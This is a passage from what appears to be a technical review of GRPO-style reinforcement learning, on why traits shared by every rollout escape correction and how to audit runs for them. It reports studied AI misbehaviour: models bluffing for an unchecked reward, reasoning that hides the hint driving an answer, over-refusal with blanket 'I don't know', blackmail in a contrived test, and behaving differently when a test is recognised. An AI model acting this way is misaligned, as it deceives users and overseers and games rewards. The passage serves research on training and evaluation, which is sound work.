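The factor h(1 − h) also made the signal fade for any nearly universal trait. If b is 1 and pr is 0.8, each bluff in a group of six bluffs and two attempts gets an average advantage of +0.05, and each attempt gets −0.15. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight bluffs, every rollout gets an advantage of zero.

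Most of the experiments used a logic puzzle with the same structure, where the model decided whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. Claiming that it followed earned a reward of b even without a valid proof. One 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the honest verdict 99 percent of the time before reinforcement learning. When an honest attempt was worth 0.8 times as much as a bluff, that rate fell to at most 3 percent, and the drop looked permanent.

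When an honest attempt was initially worth 0.95 times as much as a bluff, honesty in four runs fell to between 6 and 48 percent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. The success rate p of the remaining attempts rose with practice from 0.77 to about 0.87, so an attempt eventually earned more than a bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but better attempts no longer raised it. All nine lottery runs below the break-even point collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with a real checker ended mostly honest. This is good evidence that recovery depended on rewarding better attempts, which training could do only while the model still made attempts.

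So bluffing spread because of the reward and stayed because of the blind spot. A developer who looked only at the final model would find that every sample bluffed and might blame the blind spot for the whole problem.

Groups for other prompts also affected the outcome. Reinforcing the verdict "correct" on correct programs made the model more likely to bluff on buggy ones. In one code run where an honest attempt was worth 1.25 times as much as a bluff, the model called only 26 percent of buggy programs buggy after ten steps. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, the figure was 92 percent. But without correct programs to reinforce the opposite verdict, that model soon called every correct program buggy.

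Too large a penalty for wrong answers produces the opposite flaw. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. At the start, the model was right on 70 percent of the problems it answered. With a penalty of about 9, it ended both runs saying "I don't know" to nearly every problem. With a penalty of about 3, one run kept answering. Saying "I don't know" can therefore also become a habit that every sample shares.

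The models were small and trained for at most 200 steps, and many of the settings had only one or two runs. The evidence supports the mechanism much better than it supports the exact break-even points.

### Reasoning that hides what drove the answer

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, but the written reasoning may omit what determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

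Anthropic also tested whether more outcome-based training, which rewards only the final result, would make the reasoning more open. Disclosure improved at first, then leveled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. Because the training used math and coding problems, answers within a group could not be compared on whether they disclosed a hint, so both the early improvement and the plateau were side effects.

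Another experiment did include the undisclosed influence in training. Its environments contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer that the reward counted as right. The models learned to use the hint on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in five of six environments they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

At a disclosure rate of 2 percent, spread evenly over prompts, about 15 percent of groups of eight would contain both a rollout that mentions the hint and one that does not. But the reward depended only on the answer, so mentioning the hint did not increase it. The lack of variation and the lack of reward for disclosure would each lead the model to keep hiding the hint. Anthropic did not publish counts for individual groups or say that it used a group-relative method, so the blind spot is at most a possible explanation.

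The bluffing experiments include a newer test of the gap between what a model represents internally and what it writes. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the model's internal activations to predict whether the conclusion of a logic puzzle followed from the rules. They did not change the probe afterwards. In ten models whose honesty had collapsed, it still ranked a random true conclusion above a random false one 92 to 99 percent of the time.

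The models therefore still had information that would support the honest verdict, but they no longer gave that verdict. This shows that a behavior can disappear from the samples while the knowledge behind it remains. It doesn't show that any particular answer came from hidden reasoning, and the test covered only one puzzle and one base model.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

A checker that compares final answers gives full reward to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*. They chose 100 math problems that four trained 1.5-billion-parameter models had all answered correctly, and annotated the reasoning without knowing which model had written it. They called reasoning spurious if it contained an uncorrected error or did not adequately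 support the answer.

By this standard, 32 percent of the GRPO model's correct answers had spurious reasoning. In a smaller comparison of 4-billion-parameter models, it was 36 percent for GRPO. As a check, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol label the 1.5-billion-parameter models' reasoning. It agreed with the human label 79 percent of the time and was stricter, calling 42 percent of the GRPO model's reasoning spurious.

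The audit did not include the model from before GRPO, so it shows that the flaw was common after training but not whether training changed how common it was.

Unlike most of the studies here, this one has data on several answers to the same problem. The researchers sampled 32 answers per problem from the GRPO model and selected 126 problems with at least five correct answers. For each problem, they compared the correct answer whose reasoning was most similar to that of the other correct answers with the one whose reasoning was least similar. The reasoning was spurious in 22 percent of the most typical answers and 35 percent of the least typical.

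Spurious reasoning therefore appeared in only some of the correct answers to the same problem, but the reward gave all of those answers the same score. These samples came from the finished model, but there is little reason to think reasoning varied less during training.

Training probably still discourages bad reasoning somewhat, because wrong answers contain more of it. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and spurious reasoning appears in one of the correct answers and all four wrong ones. The net push on spurious reasoning is 4 × (1/4 − 4/4) = −3, so training discourages it overall, even though the one correct answer that contains it gets a positive advantage. Once all eight answers are correct, the group gives no training signal, and any remaining bad reasoning can persist.

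Son and colleagues also trained a model with a bonus for correct answers whose reasoning resembled that of the rest of the group. Its spurious rate in the audit was 18 percent, compared with 32 percent for ordinary GRPO. This supports the view that the samples varied in ways that training could select on. With the larger models, the rates were 29 and 36 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of 100 problems.

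Samples do share some errors, though, and a bonus for agreement could reinforce them. One economics problem was to find the price of barley in a country that imports part of its supply. Two answers gave the right price, but the one that mislabeled the imports as exports got a higher agreement score than the one that labeled them correctly.

### Harmful compliance and refusals

Habits that survive training can help or harm safety, depending on the starting model. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how training on math and code affects a model's answers to harmful requests.

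Their theory treats each answer as following one of several possible paths. For a given prompt, path r succeeds with probability g(r) and is safe with probability s(r). Training with a KL penalty of strength β has a known ideal solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each path by a weight

w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

and rescales the results to sum to one. Cho and colleagues prove that the change in average safety satisfies

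|safety after − safety before| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

where the covariance and the mean are taken over the starting model's paths. The two sides are in fact equal, because average safety after training is E[s × w]/E[w], and subtracting E[s] leaves Cov(s, w)/E[w]. Dropping the absolute values also gives the direction. Safety rises if the safer paths succeed more often and falls if they succeed less often.

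If every path is equally safe, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. This is the same blind spot, but at an idealized end point rather than in a single update. The covariance is also zero if safety varies but is unrelated to success, and Cho and colleagues prove that safety stays the same under this condition.

They also give a worst-case bound for when that condition fails, but it is weak. In their runs with 7-billion-parameter models, β was 0.0001, so the ideal solution puts practically all its probability on successful answers. If half the starting model's answers to a prompt succeed, the worst-case bound is 1, which allows safety to move across its whole range from 0 to 1.

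The theory also treats each prompt separately, but real training changes parameters that affect every prompt. The training data contained math or code and no harmful requests, so experiments are needed to show whether safety survives.

Cho and colleagues compared models before and after training on five sets of harmful requests. The average rate of harmful answers fell by 0.03 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and rose by 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the rates on the largest set, which has 1,000 requests.

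| Starting model | Harmful answers before | After verifiable rewards | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 28% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63% | 53% (GRPO), 38% (REINFORCE++) | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14% | 17% (math), 15% (code) | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 10% | 16% | 28%, 50% |

On this set, the average decline comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started with the highest rate of harmful answers and still gave them to more than half the requests after GRPO. The rate rose slightly in the other four comparisons, including from 10 to 16 percent in the largest model. These results suggest that good and bad starting habits mostly persisted, rather than that safety improved.

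The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is large, but part of the increase may be due to the training examples rather than the training method. Both fine-tuned models came from other developers, who used different examples.

The blind spot in its strict sense doesn't apply here, because no training prompt called for a refusal or a harmful answer, so the training groups never compared the two. The results fit better with the finding in *RL's Razor* that training a model on its own samples keeps it close to where it started. A developer who wants to remove harmful compliance has to include prompts that elicit it, and even then every sample may share the flaw.

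### Political refusals in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model trained partly with GRPO, often refuses questions on topics sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answers with the government's position. These refusals survived extensive training on math and code, which could suggest that every sample shared them.

DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), points to another cause for at least some refusals. The model did worse than its predecessor on a test of Chinese factual questions, and DeepSeek attributes this mainly to refusals that appeared after reinforcement learning for safety. DeepSeek says accuracy could have exceeded 70 percent without that stage. The report does not give the number of refused questions that were political. But if safety training rewarded refusing, it caused these refusals rather than failing to correct them.

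Perplexity, an AI search company, tried to remove the political refusals by training the model further on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics. It released the new version, R1 1776, in February 2025, and this version answered questions that the original had refused. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) tested a smaller model in the same series. That model answered freely at full precision, but a compressed copy gave government-aligned refusals again.

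Further training can therefore change these refusals, although the old behavior may be easy to bring back. Nobody appears to have published how often R1 refused within its training groups, so we can't tell whether ordinary GRPO could have removed the refusals if the reward had favored answering.

### Formats that start out varied

Formatting is the clearest case of variation that existed and was then lost. The models in Zhao and colleagues' *Echo Chamber* had learned to write solutions in several formats, including code and ordinary prose, before reinforcement learning made one format dominant. The smaller models tended to end up writing code and the larger ones prose.

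The reward checked only the answer, but some formats led to correct answers more often than others, so training could favor a format even though the reward didn't measure format directly. Once one format had taken over, the groups no longer contained the alternatives, and a penalty on the dominant format would have canceled out. As with bluffing, the lack of variation within groups explains why the result would be hard to reverse but not how it came about.

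A format that every sample shares can also affect how well the model does. Qwen Pilot found that reasoning was less stable when the prompt asked for an answer format the base model didn't normally use. All the rollouts for a prompt receive the same formatting instruction, so comparing them can't show how much that instruction hurts performance. To measure that, the developer would have to compare runs with different instructions.

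### Verdicts

The table applies the three questions to each flaw. "Probably" marks an inference made without counts from the training groups.

| Flaw | Did the reward depend on it? | Did it vary within groups? | Did it go with success? | Does the blind spot explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Yes, abstaining earned nothing | Probably, at first | Yes | Not its spread; perhaps its persistence once abstaining is rare |
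| Overconfidence | No | Probably, at first | Probably | Possibly, where confidence starts near its maximum |
| Bluffing for an unchecked reward | Yes | Yes, until honesty collapsed | Yes, when bluffs paid more | Its persistence, not its spread |
| Hiding a hint | No | Rarely, if at all | Probably not | Unproven, since disclosure earned nothing anyway |
| Invalid reasoning behind correct answers | No | Yes | Probably less often than valid reasoning | No |
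| Harmful compliance | No | The training prompts did not elicit it | Not applicable | No, the groups never compared it with refusal |
| Political refusals | Probably, in safety training | Unknown | Unknown | Unproven |
| One dominant format | Only through accuracy | Yes, until one format took over | Yes | Its persistence, not its spread |

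## How to audit a training run for shared traits

A developer with the stored rollouts can replace most of these inferences with counts. Knowing what to count is harder, because comparing a model's rollouts with one another shows only how they differ.

The run has to save every rollout with its prompt, reward, advantage and training step. In *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, Gupta saved each batch in full and could later compute new measures without retraining.

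### Finding candidate traits

An auditor who reads only overconfident answers may think overconfidence is normal, so the audit needs answers from outside the run for comparison. Comparing against an earlier checkpoint of the same model shows what training changed, but not habits the model already had. Comparing against another developer's model can reveal those habits, unless both models learned them from similar data. In that case, human answers to the same prompts help, though they cost more and people have habits of their own.

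*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to compare two models using only their outputs. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A third model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a model sums up each group as a hypothesis, such as that one model uses more tables. A judge model then tests the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The method found an undocumented difference in formatting between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed it, with tables in 0.7 percent of one version's answers and 13.9 percent of the other's.

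In another test, one model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, but the method found only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues later established that the model never expressed the assumption in response to the test prompts, few of which gave it an opportunity to. The choice of prompts therefore matters as much as the choice of comparison model, and an auditor of a training run should include the training prompts.

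Differences between checkpoints are easier to find if the program exaggerates them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* does this by sampling each token from altered logits:

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the logits of the two checkpoints, and α sets the strength of the amplification. On one mildly harmful request, OLMo 2 1B refused in all 50,000 samples before training with verifiable rewards and complied in about 1 of 100 afterwards. After 5 percent of that training, ordinary sampling still produced no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but amplified sampling produced it in 1 of 25. Amplification overstates how common a behavior is, so it can only identify candidate traits for further testing. It also cannot reveal a habit that both checkpoints have to the same degree.

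Some comparisons use the models' internal activity instead. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that simple tools could recover the subject of a narrow fine-tuning run from the change in activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares two models with different architectures by learning one set of features for both and looking for those that only one model uses. The paper recommends the method as a first step that needs validation by other means.

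Automated behavioral audits test for traits through conversations with the model. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an auditor model bases these conversations on 181 scenarios, and judge models score the transcripts on traits such as deceiving the user. The scores mean little alone because they depend on how many scenarios invite the behavior, so an audit should compare several models on the same scenarios. The current version is Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute's red team. Anthropic has also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for examining one behavior more closely.

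*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SURF, a program that takes a written description of a failure and searches for prompts that cause it. SURF combines short attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", into prompts. A judge scores each reply, and the next round draws more often on attributes from the highest-scoring prompts. Given a description of unwarranted contradiction, SURF found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

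The failures SURF finds are not necessarily shared by every sample. When Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts and sampled 100 replies to each version, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent. If the rate were 30 percent on every prompt, 94 percent of groups of eight would contain both failing and non-failing replies. Yet they traced several such failures in Tulu 3 to its fine-tuning data and report that later reinforcement learning did not easily remove them. A likely reason is that the reinforcement learning prompts rarely triggered these failures. The auditor can check this only by counting how often they occur in replies to those prompts.

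### Tracing a trait to an earlier stage

If the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning already shows the trait in every sample, the trait came from an earlier stage of training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposes finding the source by swapping parts between two post-training pipelines, one whose final model has the trait and one whose final model doesn't. The team used Gemini 3 Flash's pipeline as the first and Olmo 3's as the second.

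The experiment trains the untuned Gemini model on 10,000 of Olmo's fine-tuning prompts and varies only the source of the answers. If the trait appears with answers from a Gemini model but not with Olmo's original answers, it comes from the Gemini answers. If it appears with both, it may come from pretraining, or both sets of answers may leave that behavior unspecified.

Two traits depended on which model wrote the answers. One was "date confusion", in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, and the other was blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers and disappeared when Olmo did. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on only the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date removed the date confusion, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The same was true for blackmail when the team replaced or deleted the answers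 to 540 prompts that led to role-play. A third trait, expressions of distress after repeated criticism, depended little on which model wrote the answers.

These are preliminary results from supervised fine-tuning, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a group-relative run. The blackmail result is also harder to interpret than the other, because the finished Olmo model almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail. Still, a developer who traces a shared trait to fine-tuning data shouldn't expect deleting the obvious examples to remove it.

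### Counting the trait within groups

Once there is a list of candidates, a program or judge model scores every stored rollout for each trait. Suppose an audit covers 500 prompts with eight rollouts each and gives these counts:

| Type of group | Groups | Rollouts with the trait | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight show the trait | 400 | 3,200 of 3,200 | 0.7 |
| None shows it | 60 | 0 of 480 | 0.3 |
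| Mixed | 40 | 160 of 320 | 0.5 |

The trait appears in 84 percent of rollouts. If each rollout independently had an 84 percent chance of showing it, about 376 of the 500 groups would be mixed. Only 40 are, so overall prevalence is a very poor guide to how often training can compare rollouts with and without the trait.

Splitting the variance expresses this as one number. Let p_j be the share of rollouts in group j that show the trait, and p̄ the overall share. Then

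p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_j(1 − p_j) + variance of the p_j

The left side is the total variance, here 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344. The first term on the right is the within-prompt part. If four of the eight rollouts in each mixed group show the trait, it is 40/500 × 0.25 = 0.0200. The between-prompt part is the remaining 0.1144. So 15 percent of the variation lies within prompts, where training can act on it. (With eight rollouts per prompt, the within-prompt part comes out too low by a factor of 7/8 on average, which matters little here.)

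The next step is to compute the covariance between trait and reward within each group. Suppose each mixed group has four correct rollouts, one of which has the trait, and four wrong rollouts, three of which have it. The covariance in each mixed group is 1/8 − 1/2 × 1/2 = −0.125. Averaged over all 500 groups, including the 460 that contribute zero, it is −0.01. The push formula for right-or-wrong rewards gives 4 × (1/4 − 3/4) = −2 for each mixed group, so training discourages the trait in those 40 groups, the only ones that allow a comparison.

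The pooled data show the opposite relationship. Across all 4,000 rollouts, 68 percent of those with the trait are correct, against 41 percent of those without it, and the pooled covariance is about +0.036. This is entirely because the model shows the trait more often on prompts it finds easier. An auditor who looked only at the pooled figures would blame the reward, but the reward already favors rollouts without the trait and has too few comparisons between rollouts with and without it.

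Forty groups is a small sample for that conclusion. The auditor should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups, because rollouts for one prompt are not independent evidence. The calculation is also worth repeating with the logged advantages instead of the rewards, since the advantages include any division by the standard deviation.

The covariance covers only the direct signal from the reward, while the Price equation covers the whole effect of a training step. Soubki and colleagues estimate the equation's selection term by sampling answers to separate test prompts and scoring them under the model before and after the step. In their deference experiment, the estimates summed over 100 steps came within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged over runs. They recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training, not only in the final model. Tracking also lets an auditor see whether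 a trait that is now universal once varied.

### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose instead that all 4,000 rollouts show the trait. The model may still produce rollouts without it, but too rarely for the sample to include one. If it does so at rate q, the chance that n independent samples all show the trait is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 3/n. With 4,000 samples, the auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that q is below about 0.075 percent.

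Drawing several rollouts from each prompt weakens this bound. In the extreme case, each prompt yields either eight exceptions or none, so the seven extra rollouts add no information and the audit has only 500 independent observations. The bound then rises eightfold to 3/500, or 0.6 percent. For example, if half a percent of prompts always produced exceptions, a random set of 500 prompts would have an 8 percent chance of including none of them. An auditor who finds no exceptions can't tell how unevenly they are spread across prompts, so 0.6 percent is the safe figure. Drawing one rollout from each of 4,000 prompts would give the tighter bound.

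Rates often vary between prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that much of the risk of a rare harmful output often comes from the few queries most likely to produce it. In the mixed example above, most of the variation is between prompts, so the 4,000 rollouts measure the average prevalence only about as precisely as 590 independent rollouts would.

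The auditor also learns little about any single prompt from a bound on the average. If all eight rollouts for a prompt show the trait, the exception rate on that prompt could still be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The auditor also cannot use the 3,200 rollouts from the 400 uniform groups to claim a bound of 3/3,200 for those prompts, because those groups were selected for containing no exceptions. New rollouts for the same prompts would give a fair test.

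Large samples turn up exceptions to behaviors that look universal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Some of the increase may be grading error, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would add many requests to the count.

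### Estimating rates too low to sample

When exceptions occur at a rate far below 1/n, a sample of n answers nearly always contains none, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out. But the model assigns a probability to any text, including text it would almost never write. The auditor can write an answer without the trait, place it after the prompt, and multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This takes a single pass through the network.

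Jones and colleagues warn that the probability of one specific answer may not reflect how likely the behavior is, because any specific long answer is improbable. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹, whether or not it shows the trait. The probability of one specific exception is therefore a lower bound on the exception rate, but it is usually far too low to be useful.

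Scoring only the point where the behaviors diverge works better. For the claim of certainty, the auditor can cut stored derivations just before the claim and compute the probability that the model continues with "I'm not sure". If that probability averages 1 in 5,000, about one in 625 groups of eight samples would contain the phrase. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues scored every valid action this way in the locked-chest game, where the program lists the actions and the measurement is exact. They also used the resulting probabilities to calculate the expected number of successful groups.

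In ordinary text, a short phrase is a rough proxy for the behavior. The estimate will be too low if the model expresses doubt in other words or at an earlier point, and too high if it writes "I'm not sure" but then insists on its answer. The scoring must use the training run's temperature and sampling limits, because a limit can reduce a small probability to zero.

Importance sampling covers many wordings at once. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's internal activity that makes the rare behavior more common, then sample from this altered model. With p(x) the original model's probability for answer x, q(x) the altered model's, and h(x) equal to 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 if not, the estimate is the average of

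h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

An answer that the altered model writes 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as 1/1,000 of an occurrence. This weighting matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The tests covered harmful answers, sycophancy and hallucination. However, the estimate can miss kinds of exceptions that the altered model also rarely writes.

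Another method does not need an altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes pausing generation at intervals, copying partial answers that seem headed toward the rare behavior, and dropping some of the others. The method adjusts each partial answer's weight so that the final estimate is correct on average. Because all text comes from the original model, the auditor can reuse the samples if the definition of the trait changes. Both papers concern rare bad behavior in a mostly good model, but the same mathematics applies when the rare behavior is the one the developer wants.

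### What the training dashboard measures

A standard dashboard shows the loss, average reward, entropy, KL divergence and gradient size. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* adds the Advantage Collapse Rate, which is the share of zero-variance groups in a batch. A group counts as zero-variance if the standard deviation of its rewards is below a threshold, typically 0.000001.

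Across 245 training runs on math, the rate early in training correlated with final accuracy at −0.79. On the fitted line, a run with a rate of 0.2 ends at about 45 percent accuracy and one with a rate of 0.6 at about 34 percent. The runs also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, so the line doesn't show how much lowering the rate would improve a given run's accuracy. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean failure. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) notes that a group in which every rollout succeeds gives no advantage but indicates reliable performance.

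But the rate depends only on rewards, so a run in which every group resembled the eight confident derivations would score a perfect zero. The paper's remedy, adding virtual reward values to collapsed groups, is also based on rewards, not traits.

The share of zero-variance groups can hold steady while the model's behavior changes. When Gupta trained a small Qwen model on Countdown with RLOO, that share stayed near 28 percent for all 100 steps. At the start, nearly all of those groups consisted of wrong answers in the right format, but by the end, most consisted of correct answers. Rollouts with no answer also rose from 2 to 26 percent, almost all of them because the model was still searching when it reached the length limit. Gupta found these changes by tracking each kind of answer separately.

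A developer can track any trait by charting the percentage of groups in which all, some or none of the rollouts show it. In the worked example, these are 80, 8 and 12 percent. A falling share of mixed groups while the trait is still spreading would be an early warning, and detecting it requires only scoring the rollouts.

### Where the audit itself can fail

A judge model can have the same flaw as the model under audit. An overconfident judge, for example, may treat a claim of certainty as a sign of a good answer. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each score every Petri transcript, which guards against flaws specific to one developer's models but not against a flaw all three share. The auditor can test a judge by giving it answers that people have written without the trait. If the judge recognizes only half of these answers, it would miss half of the rollouts that lack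 the trait, and the bound of 0.075 percent would double to 0.15 percent.

The opposite error creates false exceptions. If a judge misses the trait in 2 percent of the rollouts that have it, about 60 of the 400 uniform groups will appear mixed, more than the 40 groups that really are mixed. Two percent would be good for a model judge; the one in Son and colleagues' audit disagreed with the human label far more often. A person should therefore read the apparent exceptions before they are used to compute a covariance.

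Defining a trait too narrowly has a similar effect. If the trait is "says 'I am certain'", a rollout that says "this is definitely correct" counts as an exception, so the groups look mixed even though every answer is equally overconfident. The comparison tools can suggest such narrow definitions. For the formatting difference in Gemini, one method tested by Kempf and colleagues reported more vertical bars and hyphens, while the other reported more tables. Scoring each trait at two levels of detail, such as one phrase and any unhedged claim, exposes the problem because fewer groups, or none, will look mixed at the broader level.

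Audit prompts may also differ from the training prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. A trait that seems universal in Petri's conversations may vary on the training prompts, or never come up there. Anthropic also urges caution about frequencies from audits that deliberately search for failures. Auditors can determine what training can correct only from counts on the training prompts.

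Models can behave differently when they recognize a test. More realistic scenarios in Petri reduced signs of this in Claude models by a median of 47 percent. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish goes further by using the system prompt and software from real deployments. Stored training rollouts partly avoid this problem because they are the samples the updates used, regardless of how the model interpreted its situation.

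### Choosing between a new reward and new samples

When mixed groups are rare, their covariance is too uncertain to show whether the reward penalizes the trait. The auditor can instead test the reward function directly by taking 50 stored rollouts, rewriting each to remove only the trait, and scoring both versions. A reward that checks only the final answer will score both versions the same, so it has to change. If the rewritten versions score higher, the reward is adequate and the model needs to start producing answers without the trait. For a learned reward model, people should check that the rewriting changed nothing else that might affect the score.

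In the worked example, the mixed groups suggest that the reward already favors answers without the trait. If the rewriting test shows the same preference on the 400 uniform prompts, the developer should keep the reward and get new samples for those prompts. Whether 40 mixed groups is too few depends on the length of the run, because the number of useful comparisons matters more than their share of the total.

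| Mixed groups on the training prompts | Reward for answers without the trait | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Higher | Neither yet; keep measuring, and check the KL penalty if the trait persists |
| Common | Equal or lower | The reward |
| Rare or absent | Higher | The samples |
| Rare or absent | Equal or lower | Both |
| None, because the prompts never call for the behavior | Unknown until tested on suitable prompts | The samples, starting with new prompts; the reward too if it fails the test |

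## Rewarding the trait and changing the advantage formula

The simplest repairs leave sampling unchanged and alter only how the program scores rollouts or turns scores into advantages. If the reward ignores a trait that only some rollouts in a group have, adding a score for that trait fixes the problem. This doesn't help when all the rollouts for a prompt share the trait, whether it appears on every prompt or varies between prompts. Researchers have also proposed many new advantage formulas, mostly for groups whose rewards are all equal, but these don't correct shared traits either.

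### A bonus for honesty

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a judge adds 0.2 whenever a rollout is honest about how sure it is. Two of eight rollouts are correct. One of the two correct rollouts is honest, and so are three of the six wrong ones. Honesty is equally common in both sets, so a plain correctness reward would put no push on it. With the bonus, GRPO gives these advantages:

| | Correct, honest | Correct, not honest | Wrong, honest | Wrong, not honest |
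|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty varies | +1.91 | +1.46 | −0.34 | −0.79 |
| No rollout is honest | none | +1.73 | none | −0.58 |
| Every rollout is honest | +1.73 | none | −0.58 | none |

When honesty varies, the advantages of the four honest rollouts sum to about +0.9. In the other two rows, the bonus does not change the advantages.

The bonus needed depends on what honesty tends to occur with. For a bonus of w, the covariance between the trait and the total reward is

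Cov(correctness, trait) + w × Var(trait)

In an earlier example, doubt appeared in one of two correct answers and five of six wrong ones. Its covariance with correctness is −0.0625 and its variance is 0.1875, so training favors doubt only if the bonus exceeds 1/3. A bonus of 0.2 would weaken the push against doubt from −1.15 to about −0.49 but not reverse it. A developer can estimate the minimum bonus from stored rollouts before training. If every rollout shows the trait, the covariance and variance are both zero and no bonus is large enough.

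### Scoring stated confidence

The best-tested trait reward asks the model for a number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, after each answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy.

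A model gains nothing under this reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. This does not hold for every scoring rule. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

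Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a modified GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Below, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
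|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On math, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate classifier trained to predict whether the ordinary model was right did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07. However, it requires running a second large model, and it generalized less well to other tasks, where its error was 0.24.

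This is strong evidence that a reward can correct overconfidence when stated confidence varies. If all eight rollouts state the same confidence q, each correct one earns 1 − (1 − q)² and each wrong one earns −q², a gap of 2q. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the gap and leaves the same advantages as a plain correctness check. If all eight state 100 percent confidence and six are wrong, their overconfidence therefore gets no correction, even though each wrong rollout loses a full point. If one of the six states 25 percent instead, it gets an advantage of +0.38, against −0.72 for the other wrong answers. RLCR's success suggests that stated confidence differed within many of its groups, probably because a number is easier to vary than a habit of phrasing.

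The RLCR result is compatible with Ma and colleagues' 2026 proof that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. The proof concerns the direction of a single update under a correctness reward, while the RLCR result concerns which outputs score highest under a different reward.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer can also reward the model for not answering. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. An abstention therefore scores higher than a wrong answer in the same group, instead of the same.

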